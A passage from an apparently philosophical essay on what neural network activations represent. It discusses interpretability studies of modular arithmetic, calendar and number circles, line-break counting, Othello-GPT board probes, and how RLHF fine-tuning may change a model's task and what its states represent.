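Nanda and colleagues tested this account with ablations, which remove part of a network's activity to see what it contributes. Removing any of the five circles from the final scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five circles lowered it by 70%. In the output of the feed-forward step, ten directions carry the circles' sines and cosines. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

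This is a good candidate for an exploited correspondence. Three numbers stand in the relation H when a + b = c on the clock, and their vectors stand in the relation V when the angles for a and b add up to the angle for c. The network passes the test of causal sensitivity because it combines the coordinates in the same way whichever numbers they belong to. It also does well on success relevance, because the loss fell when the researchers deleted whatever didn't fit the pattern of sines and cosines. Accuracy was already near 100%, so the network mostly just gave right answers higher probability. Training shaped the network to give these answers, and it also gives them for pairs that were not in its training data.

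A network that had only memorized its examples would not meet these conditions, because it could store an answer for each pair regardless of the angles between its embeddings. Nanda and colleagues found that this network memorized its examples at first. The circles developed gradually between about the 1,400th and 9,400th pass, while accuracy on new pairs was still low. The network then lost its memorized answers, because training also penalized large weights. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat this kind of change as a sign of "principled understanding", in which one rule replaces a collection of facts.

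What the vectors represent is less definite than their labels suggest, however. Doubling every number on the clock keeps all the sums true, since 2a + 2b = 2c whenever a + b = c. So the network would do just as well if its symbol for 1 stood for 2, its symbol for 2 stood for 4, and so on. A clock of 113 numbers has 112 labellings that work. Correlation ruled out the mirror image of the four-cell rat's map, but nothing connects this network's symbols with quantities. Its vectors are therefore best described as representing how the 113 symbols combine.

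### One circle, two algorithms

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two networks to add on a clock of 59 numbers. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer. The other had fixed attention weights, so it couldn't use attention to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's. Both networks arranged their embeddings in circles. The ordinary transformer added angles, a method they call Clock, but the other network used a different method they call Pizza.

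The Pizza algorithm starts with the midpoint between the two numbers. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), which is at 210°. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is also at 210°, though further from the centre, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is directly opposite, at 30°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 on the clock lie on one line through the centre, and each of the other answers has its own line. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is on, like finding the right slice of a pizza. This requires absolute values, which a feed-forward step can easily compute.

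The drawback is that midpoints near the centre are hard to tell apart. The identities for cosines and sines give

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction depends on the sum, but the distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 9 and 5, this distance is 0.5. For opposite numbers it is 0, so 1 + 7 and 3 + 9 have the same midpoint even though the answers are 8 and 12. The two algorithms therefore give an answer c different scores:

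Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. This network got 33% of the sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because numbers that are almost opposite on one circle can be close together on another. The ordinary transformer got 100% with three circles.

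In the Pizza network, the distance between the two embeddings matches how far apart the two numbers are on the circle, and it affects the scores, so it passes the test of causal sensitivity. But it fails the test of success relevance, because the network's dependence on it only makes the answers worse. The network finds the sum from the direction of the midpoint, and the distance represents nothing. You couldn't learn this from a picture of the embeddings, since both networks have circles.

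Small changes in training can also lead to other solutions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for one abstract algorithm behind them all. Even if Clock and Pizza turn out to be versions of one algorithm, we would still have to look inside each network to see which relation its processing depends on.

When the task changes, the circle changes too. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a transformer that learned to multiply on a clock instead of adding, and finds that it turns multiplication into addition. A clock of seven numbers shows how this is possible. Starting at 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3 gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. If the numbers are placed around a circle in this order, each step represents multiplying by 3, rather than adding a fixed amount as it would on a circle made for addition. Two numbers can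 then be multiplied by adding their steps from 1. For example, 2 is two steps from 1 and 6 is three, so their product is five steps from 1, at 5. This is correct because 2 × 6 is 12, which is 5 more than 7.

### Days and months in language models

The networks described so far learned only arithmetic. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found similar circles in language models trained on ordinary text. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B both represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same for the months.

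They then gave three models problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", and counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than the others.

| Model | Days (out of 49) | Months (out of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

Random guessing would get about 7 days and 12 months right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task.

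For the other two models, Engels and colleagues tested whether the circle affects the answer. They took the activation at the word for the starting day, moved it to a different day's position on the circle, and replaced everything else in the activation with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one for the other day. They conclude that the models calculate with these circles.

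The experiment shows that later layers use the position on the circle to tell which day the prompt named. But a model could do that with a look-up table that has one entry for each of the seven positions. Each position would then have correlational content, like a single place cell. If the model adds angles, the angle from Monday to Wednesday must also matter, and moving the starting day can't show whether it does.

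### Why word statistics produce circles

Circles for days and months can also form in models that never do calendar arithmetic. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces them to a pattern in text. How often two months' names occur together, adjusted for how common each name is, depends mostly on the interval between the months. For example, January and March are about as strongly associated as June and August. This pattern is called translation symmetry because the associations stay about the same if you shift every month by the same amount.

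The four seasons make a simple example. Suppose that a season's name has a PMI of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it, and −1 with the opposite season. A program like word2vec, with one vector for each word, tries to give the vectors these dot products. It can do so exactly with

winter (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0), autumn (0, −1)

The points for the seasons are evenly spaced around a circle in the right order. Only rotations and reflections preserve all the dot products, so the program has to put the seasons in a circle.

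Karkada and colleagues prove that, for the twelve months of the year, this symmetry makes the embeddings' coordinates rise and fall like waves over the year. The strongest pair of waves rises and falls once a year, and those two coordinates trace a circle. Weaker waves with shorter periods add ripples to the circle. The researchers found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models.

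The circle remained even when they removed every direct co-occurrence between months from the Wikipedia statistics. They explain that many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more with "December" and "beach" more with "August", so the months' relationships to the rest of the vocabulary put them in order. Analogies such as king and queen also remain after direct co-occurrences between their words are removed, for much the same reason. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to other symmetries and use it to explain why language models arrange objects in the night sky on a sphere.

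This means the calendar circles can be explained as by-products, like the representations of colours and cities, so finding a circle in a model is not evidence that the model calculates with it.

### Numbers on a coil

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked at how three language models add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activation for a number a is close to a combination of a itself and four circles:

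a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

T is the period, or how far you count before you return to the same point. On the circle with a period of 10, 27 and 37 are in the same place because they have the same last digit. The circle with a period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a generalized helix.

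To find out whether the models use it, they gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the activation for that number with the activation for the right number, or with an approximation to it, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose.

| Replacement | Largest rise in score |
|---|---|
| The full activation | 8.34 |
| A helix with four circles | 7.21 |
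| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine main directions of the activations | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix does nearly as well as the full activation, and most of the effect comes from the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

At the last position in the prompt, the activations resemble a helix for the sum a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that attention heads bring the two numbers' helices to this position, feed-forward steps combine them with something like the Clock algorithm, and later layers turn the result into an answer. But they could not isolate the calculation that combines the helices, and they point out that Clock might be only one of several methods the models use.

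### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used these number circles to find out how Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the calendar circle.

The evidence comes from interchange interventions, the swaps that Geiger and colleagues use to test for causal abstraction. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activation that carries the result of "6 + 8 =" and put it into a question about months. The model usually answered "February". When they moved the result for "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month. The model also represented 9 and 21 differently at this stage, although both correspond to September. If it had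 computed the answer by rotating around a calendar circle, the two would have ended up at the same point.

The swaps also help locate the model's errors. The model did badly on questions that went past the end of the year. When it got a question wrong, such as the month twenty months after October, the internal sum it passed to the addition problem was still correct (30 in this example) in 63% of swaps. So the error usually comes from converting the sum into a month, which the model's inputs and outputs alone would not reveal.

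The addition happens mainly in the feed-forward step of layer 18, where 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the total, do most of it. Turning them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while turning off all the others in that step reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, each of which computes the sum on a circle with a different period. For 18 + 4, one group represents that the sum is even, another that it is 2 more than a multiple of 5, and another that its last digit is 2. Turning off the two neurons for odd and even shifted the model's probability from the right month towards its neighbours. You would expect this mistake if the circle with a period of 2 represents whether the sum is odd or even.

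This model does calculate on circles, but they are based on the decimal system, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than the calendar's 12 months or 7 days. At the final position, the calendar circle reappears only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has done the addition. This suggests another reading of the experiment by Engels and colleagues. Moving an activation around the calendar circle may change the answer by changing which month the model looks up and turns into a number, without the circle's angles playing any part.

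Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions about later dates. To steer the model's answers reliably, they had to make their changes to the number circles ten times as strong as the model's own activity, so other parts of the activation probably contribute to the answers too.

People nearly always write the true sum after "27 + 5 =", so it is hard to say whether the number circles represent sums of numbers or the numerals that people usually write after such expressions. It is safer to claim only that the model relies on relations among its vectors that match addition, and that this explains its success with sums it has rarely or never seen.

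### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If angles on the weekday circle represent time, a point between Monday and Tuesday should represent a time between them, perhaps Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral 7B. The activation for "Monday" was slightly closer to Tuesday after "very late on" and slightly closer to Sunday after "very early on".

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B. Giving a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Unrelated words such as "very rainy" moved the activation about as much. The researchers then pushed the activation for "Wednesday" around the circle in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but a push of the same size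 in a direction off the circle changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also moved an early activation around the circle at a constant speed and watched the model's output. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. In nearly 50,000 passages of ordinary text that ended with a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle. We should expect this if each position just identifies a day.

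### Counting characters to the end of a line

The AI company Anthropic's study of line breaking is the clearest example in a language model. Many documents, such as old emails, start a new line before the current one exceeds a fixed number of characters, so a model that predicts such text also has to predict the line breaks. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to estimate how many characters are already in the line, how wide the lines are and whether the next word will fit.

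Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They re-wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks well at every width. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the set-up with freely available models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts the breaks.

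Gurnee and colleagues averaged an early layer's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of their variation. Ten features divide the curve among them, each active over a certain range of counts. The researchers compare these features to place cells. Their content, like that of place cells considered alone, could be purely correlational, and a simple estimate of the count would be enough for many purposes.

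The model has a second curve for the width of the line, and certain attention heads compare it with the curve for the current character count. The query carries the count, and the key at the previous line break carries the width. Each head in effect rotates one curve against the other, so the attention score is highest when the count is a few characters less than the width.

A simplified version with a single circle shows why the curves are useful. Suppose each character is 2° further round, and a head rotates the count by another five characters. The score is then

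cos(2° × (width − count − 5))

| Width | Count | Characters left | Score on the circle | Width × count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 1 | 2,250 |
| 80 | 75 | 5 | 1 | 6,000 |
| 80 | 45 | 35 | 0.5 | 3,600 |

The score on the circle is the same whenever five characters are left, whatever the line width. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, a dot product would multiply the two. The last column shows that this would not help, since a line with 35 characters left gets a higher value than one with five.

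The output of one such head is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17, so the model uses several heads with different rotations. Their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter. Later layers compare the result with the length of the word the model is about to predict.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they removed the six directions that carry the character count, which made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. Second, they changed the count in a text whose lines were 50 characters wide. The last line had reached 42 characters, so the next word, "aluminum", would not fit with its space and full stop, and the model normally started a new line. Replacing the activation for 42 with the average activation for a different count changed whether it did.

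This case meets Shea's conditions well. The vehicles are the vectors for the count and the width. The relation between them is how closely they line up after the rotation, and the attention heads respond to this alignment in the same way at every width. The alignment corresponds to the number of characters left in the line, which matters for the task the model was trained on. If someone changes the count from 42 to 20, the model represents the line as shorter than it is, and this error explains why it prints a word that doesn't fit. Gurnee and colleagues also found character sequences that interfere with particular heads and disrupt the model's tracking of position, which they compare to visual illusions.

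It also avoids the dispute about text-only models, because the number of characters in a line is a fact about the text itself.

The model does more than count tokens, although lines with more characters usually have more tokens as well. Heads in the first layer start by multiplying the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then adjust the estimate according to whether the tokens are longer or shorter than average. Heads in the next layer refine it further. These corrections bring the estimate closer to the number of characters, which determines where a line ends. The estimate is still rough. Probes that read the count after this stage are typically off by about five characters, though part of that error may come from the probes themselves.

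Some details of the curve probably represent nothing. The curve ripples, so two counts some distance apart can have more similar vectors than two closer counts. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced these ripples in a simulation without text, in which 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attracted their near neighbours and repelled the rest. The ripples seem to come from packing many distinguishable points into few dimensions. They affect the attention scores slightly, but softmax makes the effect small, and the model would not predict line breaks any better if the ripples matched something in the text.

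## What an Othello model represents about the board

Language models train on so many kinds of text that it is often hard to say what their success depends on. This is easier to work out for a board game, because the rules determine exactly what a player needs to know to make a legal move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from Othello games. Other researchers have since examined their model, Othello-GPT, to find out whether and how it tracks the board.

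### Why the model needs the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, one playing black and the other white. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

With the rows lettered A to H and the columns numbered, the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If black opens at C5, it traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White then has one disc left, on E4, and its legal replies are C4, C6 and E6, each of which traps one black disc between the new disc and E4.

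The model has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. Its embeddings start out random, so they don't encode that C4 is next to C5, or even that there is a board. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of legal but otherwise random moves. Any legal move could come next, so the model does best by dividing its probability among all of them. This requires information about which squares are empty and who owns each disc. You can work out both from the list of moves, but it takes some effort, because a disc can change owner many times after a player places it.

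In games the model had not seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not just memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that open at C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. This version's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time, even though the test games included that opening.

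### Reading and rewriting the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, compared with as little as 1.7% for nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks.

As with the maps of cities, the probe might have computed the board itself. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe could learn the rules of Othello during training, recover the list of moves from the activations, and work out the board from those. The same kind of probe was wrong at least 25.4% of the time when Li and colleagues applied it to an untrained transformer, so the trained model had evidently done much of the computation. Showing that the model uses the result requires an intervention.

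In the position after C5, for example, you could edit the model's activations until the probe classifies D5 as still white. On that board, white's legal moves would be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. If the model uses the information the probe reads, it should predict these five moves. No real game can reach this position, because black's disc on C5 has captured nothing.

Li and colleagues ran 1,000 such tests on boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 on boards that it can't. They counted an error for each legal move missing from the model's top predictions and for each illegal move among them. Measured against the edited boards, the model's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors for the reachable boards and 2.59 for the unreachable ones. After the edits, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06.

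Like the octopus on the telegraph cable, the model has only encountered sequences of symbols. But whether its states are about the world or about text matters less here than it did for cities, because the state of the board determines which moves are legal and so explains the model's success without any further fact about how people write. Redescribing each board as a fact about text, such as "the moves so far belong to the group that leads to this position", would not cover the unreachable boards. No sequence of legal moves leads to them, yet the model's predictions fitted them too.

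### Mine and yours

The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained new linear probes on the same model to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours", according to whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was.

| Probe | Best accuracy |
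|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows why the linear probe for colour did so badly. Let s be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Then

m = t × s

is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". To get the colour back from m, a probe has to multiply by t, but a linear probe can only add up weighted numbers. It can still tell whether a square is empty. Over a game of 60 moves, the number of empty squares falls from 60 to zero, so on average about 47% of the 64 squares are empty. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 47% + ½ × 53% ≈ 74% of the time, which is close to what the linear probe achieved.

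The task explains why the model would use this code. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, not on their colour. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the legal moves would stay the same.

Consider a made-up neuron that checks for one way in which C4 could be legal. Let e be 1 if C4 is empty and 0 if it isn't, and let m be 0 for an empty square. The neuron computes

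max(0, e − m(D4) + m(E4) − 2)

After black opens at C5, it is white's turn. C4 is empty, D4 is "yours" and E4 is "mine", so the result is 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. If any of these three conditions fails, the result is 0. The same neuron works for both players. The board has 960 patterns like this, in which an empty square, one or more opposing discs and one of the player's own discs lie in a line. (There are 336 along rows, 336 along columns and 364 along diagonals, minus 76 that would start on the four central squares.) If the network coded discs as black and white, it would need a separate neuron for each player, or 1,920 to cover all the patterns.

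The model seems to compute quite directly whether a disc is "mine" or "yours". Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to every other move. Because the players alternate, some of these heads attend to one player's moves and others to the opponent's. The model therefore doesn't need to compute a disc's colour and then compare it with whose turn it is.

To test the new code, they added a vector to the activations in the direction of "mine", "yours" or "empty". Changing a disc's owner left an average of 0.10 errors, and emptying an occupied square left 0.02. Without the edits, the average was about 2.7 in both cases. This method worked at least as well as Li and colleagues' more complicated edits.

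A nonlinear probe can read a disc's colour from the model with 98.7% accuracy, so the model clearly carries information about colour. But whether the disc is the player's or the opponent's explains the model's success more directly, so on Shea's account it is the better candidate for what the model represents. Nanda and colleagues warn against assuming that a model divides up the world as we do. For example, a model that had to calculate gravity might represent the square of the distance between two objects, because Newton's law uses the square. A researcher looking for the distance itself might conclude that the model represents distance in a strangely nonlinear way.

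### The same game with a different task

Li and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on about 112,000 championship games. The rules and tokens were the same, but this network had to predict experts' moves, which depend on more than what is legal.

To see which squares influenced a prediction, the researchers changed the owner of one disc at a time in the model's activations and measured how much the probability of its top move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost all ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the model trained on championship games, which makes sense because a strong player also considers how the move affects the rest of the board.

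The difference in task may be only part of the explanation. The championship model was trained on less than a hundredth as many games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. Even the best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of its squares. A cleaner comparison would train both models on the same number of games, perhaps using millions played by a strong Othello program.

### Sixty-four detectors or one map?

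In Othello-GPT, the vehicles are positions along directions in activation space, with separate directions for each square. The position along the direction for D4 correlates with who owns D4, and later processing uses it because of that correlation, so it has correlational content. But the squares are also spatially related. For instance, C4, D4 and E4 lie in a line. Does any relation among the vehicles represent these spatial relations?

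In the made-up neuron for C4, no vehicle represents the fact that the three squares lie in a line. The neuron works because its weights pick out the right squares. If you moved D4 and E4 to other directions in the activation space and changed the weights to match, it would work just as well. Shea argues that a step in a computation can depend on a fact without any vehicle representing it. The neuron is useful only because the three squares lie in a line, but it doesn't make that fact available for other parts of the network to use in their calculations. At most, the network represents the line implicitly.

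Othello-GPT has a relation among its vehicles that might represent which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues plotted the vectors that their probes used for each square and found that those for neighbouring squares formed a rough grid, which was clearer in trained networks than in an untrained one. They suggest that the grid may just reflect correlations between neighbouring squares, and they didn't test whether the model uses it. One could test this by changing the angles between the vectors and adjusting the later weights so that they still read every square correctly. If the model still predicted legal moves, the grid would be a by-product.

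Some philosophers doubt that a map really differs from a set of detectors, states that each respond to one kind of condition and trigger one kind of response. Artiga describes a cell in a cricket's hearing organ that fires when it detects the ultrasound of a hunting bat. Suppose the cell fires 50 times as fast when it is on as when it is off, and the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary noise. Then a relation between the cell's two states matches a relation between the two sounds, and the cricket escapes because the right state goes with the right sound. Morgan, Nirshberg and Shapiro, and Facchin have argued on similar grounds that detectors meet the usual definition of a structural representation.

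Artiga thinks the two sides are using different definitions, and sets out five, each adding a requirement to the one before. If a drug made the cell fire 100 times as fast instead of 50 times, but still only for ultrasound, the cricket would escape just as often. So the cricket uses the cell's states but not the relation between them.

| Added requirement | A mechanism that meets it |
|---|---|
| A structural correspondence explains how the system uses its vehicles | The cricket's ultrasound cell |
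| The system uses the relation between vehicles as well | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar |
| Some part of the system responds to that relation | Neurons for "yellow" and "round" that fire in step when one object is both |
| The system performs varied operations on the vehicles | An insect that finds food by comparing its view with a remembered one |
| The system can do this without current input | The rat's map |

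The experiments on Othello-GPT show only that it meets the loosest of these definitions. In the hypothesis about neurons that fire in step, firing together means "these belong to the same object" for any pair of features. Othello-GPT would need a similar relation between directions, one that meant "these squares are neighbours" anywhere on the board, and later layers would have to respond to it.

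Shea answers the related objection that structural representation is just correlation under another name by arguing that a system could use a relation that carries no correlational information. For example, groups of neurons can settle spontaneously into a repeating cycle. Suppose a cycle of ten steps happened to match ten stages in the life of a plant. An animal could then use the time between steps to work out the time between stages, even though the plant had no influence on the cycle. In a structural representation, the same relation also has the same significance for many different vehicles, so the system can use it in new combinations.

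Artiga is not convinced that structure is what makes the stricter cases good examples of representation. The rat's ability to plan without current input, for instance, might alone explain why its map is such a clear case. Artiga also doubts that the added requirements tend to occur together in nature.

In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin separates the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of what makes it represent one thing and not another. Much of the dispute over detectors concerns the first question. Even someone who thinks detectors are too simple to count as representations would want to know whether Othello-GPT uses relations between squares, because this affects how the model would handle unfamiliar positions.

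Facchin also distinguishes four things that philosophers call structural representations. One is a map, a single vehicle whose parts are related in the same way as the parts of what it represents. Another is a simulation, in which changes from one internal state to the next mirror changes in the thing represented. An ordinary Othello program is a simulation in this sense, because it stores the board and updates it after every move:

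new board = f(move, old board)

A network could represent every square correctly without working in this way.

### Many small rules

Othello-GPT probably doesn't update the board move by move. A game can last 60 moves and the model has only eight layers, so it can't apply each move's flips to the previous board one after another. Nanda and colleagues did find directions for the discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting one of these directions changed the model's predictions much as you would expect if the flip had not happened, with an average of 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

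A 2024 report called *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that the model works out the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. The evidence doesn't exclude the possibility that the model also uses a single compact method. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* defines candidate rules for flips. Each rule specifies a direction, a number of discs and a square, and applies if exactly that many of one player's discs lie in that direction before the other player's disc on that square.

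Some rules could be even simpler. A disc in a corner can't be flipped, because no line has squares on both sides of it. To know who owns the disc on A1, the model only needs to know who played it. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) reports that an Othello model has features for the stability of discs. A stable disc is one that the opponent can't flip. Knowing which discs are stable would help even a model that only has to predict legal moves, because later moves can't change who owns them.

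The model may also have ways of finding legal moves without the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer from which they could read the complete board with the first layer whose top predictions were all correct. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the model may need to represent only that a square is empty and has certain discs around it. But it still uses the board at this stage. When the researchers edited the model's representation of the board after the thirtieth move, the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11.

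Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. The models learned very similar features for the board, which the researchers consider much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier experiments gave. This similarity suggests that the task leads networks of different designs to keep track of the squares. But all seven could do so with collections of small rules, and similar features wouldn't reveal this.

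Commenters on the 2024 report suggested that a collection of rules may be close to the best method available to a network of this design. They also suggested looking for something like the grokking seen in modular addition, where longer training replaced memorized answers with a general method.

### Is this just a look-up table?

If the model has hundreds of separate rules, you might wonder whether it represents anything. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) contrasts representation with a look-up table, which can't go beyond its stored entries. For example, you can't look up 13 × 12 in a table of products that stops at 12 × 12. Yetman proposes four conditions that together suffice for a state to represent a feature, and argues that Othello-GPT meets them.

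| Condition | What it requires | Evidence in Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The state reduces uncertainty about the feature | Probes read the owner of each square |
| Exploitability | The system is able to use this information | A simple linear probe can read it, so later layers should be able to as well |
| Behaviour | Using the information makes the system's behaviour robust | The model predicts legal moves in unfamiliar games |
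| Role | The state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour | Editing a square changes the predicted moves |

Shea holds that content depends on success, but Yetman requires only robust behaviour. For example, someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they are still using a map.

Yetman's main evidence against a look-up table is that a version of Othello-GPT trained without games opening at C5 still predicted legal moves in them. The model could not have stored those games, so this rules out a table of whole games. It does not rule out a table of small patterns, because games with the other three openings contain the same lines of squares, and the model could have learned all 960 patterns from them.

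Yetman also warns that good behaviour alone can't show how a system works. A driver going to her children's school might have a mental map of the neighbourhood, or she might just know that taking every second right turn will get her there. Her rule fails if one of those turns is closed. But how robust a rule is depends on where you use it, and a large enough collection of small rules could be very robust within ordinary games of Othello.

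A model can use something like a look-up table and still have representations. A table of games would match each list of moves with an answer, but a table of patterns takes as input who owns particular squares, which the model must first work out. The edits are good evidence that it does. In that case, the model represents facts about individual squares, and the table would replace only the relations between them.

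An experiment could test whether the model also has a general representation of which squares are in line. You could remove from the training data every game in which a player could have captured a disc on A2 by playing at A1, with A3 as the other end of the line. (Removing only the games where someone made this capture would teach the model that the move is illegal.) You could then test the model on positions where only this capture makes A1 legal. A model with a separate rule for each pattern would have no rule for this one, so it should give A1 a low probability. If it predicted A1 anyway, it would probably be using a relation between neighbouring squares learned from other parts of the board.

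## How fine-tuning changes the task and the content

The two Othello networks had the same design and the same rules to learn, but one had to predict legal moves and the other experts' moves. Chatbots allow a closer comparison, because a single network learns one task and then another. Developers first train it to predict text (pre-training), then train it further to give good answers (fine-tuning).

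Williams argues, as do Coelho Mollo and Millière, that fine-tuning can give a model a new task function, an outcome its history has shaped it to produce. If they are right, some of the model's vectors could come to represent the world even if they represented only text before.

### What each stage rewards

Pre-training raises the probability of whatever token came next in a human text. For example, many people have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is a myth. If a text asks whether it is visible and the writer answered "yes", training makes the model more likely to predict "yes". Training penalizes a false continuation only if the writer wrote something else.

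The best-known kind of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect prompts that might lead to bad answers, such as a request for bomb-making instructions or a factual question with only one true answer. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and people rank them by norms such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

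The reward model gives each answer a number, r. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the function that word2vec uses to turn dot products into probabilities. If nine out of ten raters prefer "no" to "yes" in answer to the question about the Great Wall, then r is higher for "no" by log 9, or about 2.2.

Developers usually also penalize the model for moving too far from its pre-trained probabilities. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best the model can do is to make each answer's new probability proportional to

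old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose the pre-trained model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. With β = 1, the odds of "no" rise by a factor of 9, and its probability becomes 86%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the factor is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula explains why fine-tuning tends to favour some of the answers a model could already give over others.

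### Poland moves its capital

To show how the task affects what counts as a mistake, Williams imagines that Poland's capital officially changes from Warsaw to Kraków. Few people hear the news, so most people still complete "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the model, so it also outputs "Warsaw".

| The model's task | "Warsaw" before the move | "Warsaw" after the move |
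|---|---|---|
| Predict what people write | Success | Success |
| Name the capital | Success | Failure |

The model outputs "Warsaw" whichever row of the table applies, so we can't tell from its behaviour which one does. Williams looks instead at why training kept that answer, and compares the model to a frog. Frogs snap at little black things that fly past, and they kept this habit because the things were usually flies, which fed them. A frog that catches something else has therefore failed, even if the thing was little, black and flying.

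In pre-training, the model learned to output "Warsaw" as the capital of Poland because people had written it. They wrote it because it was true, but if they had all made the same mistake, the model would have learned to repeat it. In fine-tuning, raters who care about accuracy prefer "Warsaw" because it is the capital. So if Poland later moved its capital, a purely pre-trained model that output "Warsaw" would still be performing its task of predicting what people wrote, but a model fine-tuned to give true answers would be making a mistake.

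The rat kept running to the same place because it found food there, not because it reached a particular spot. So if someone moves the food and the rat runs to the old place, it fails. If raters checked the model's answers against the facts of the day, there is a similar reason to say that its task is to give the current capital. You might object that fine-tuning only taught the model to name whichever city was the capital at the time, so "Warsaw" is still correct. But the same objection would count the rat's run to the old place as a success.

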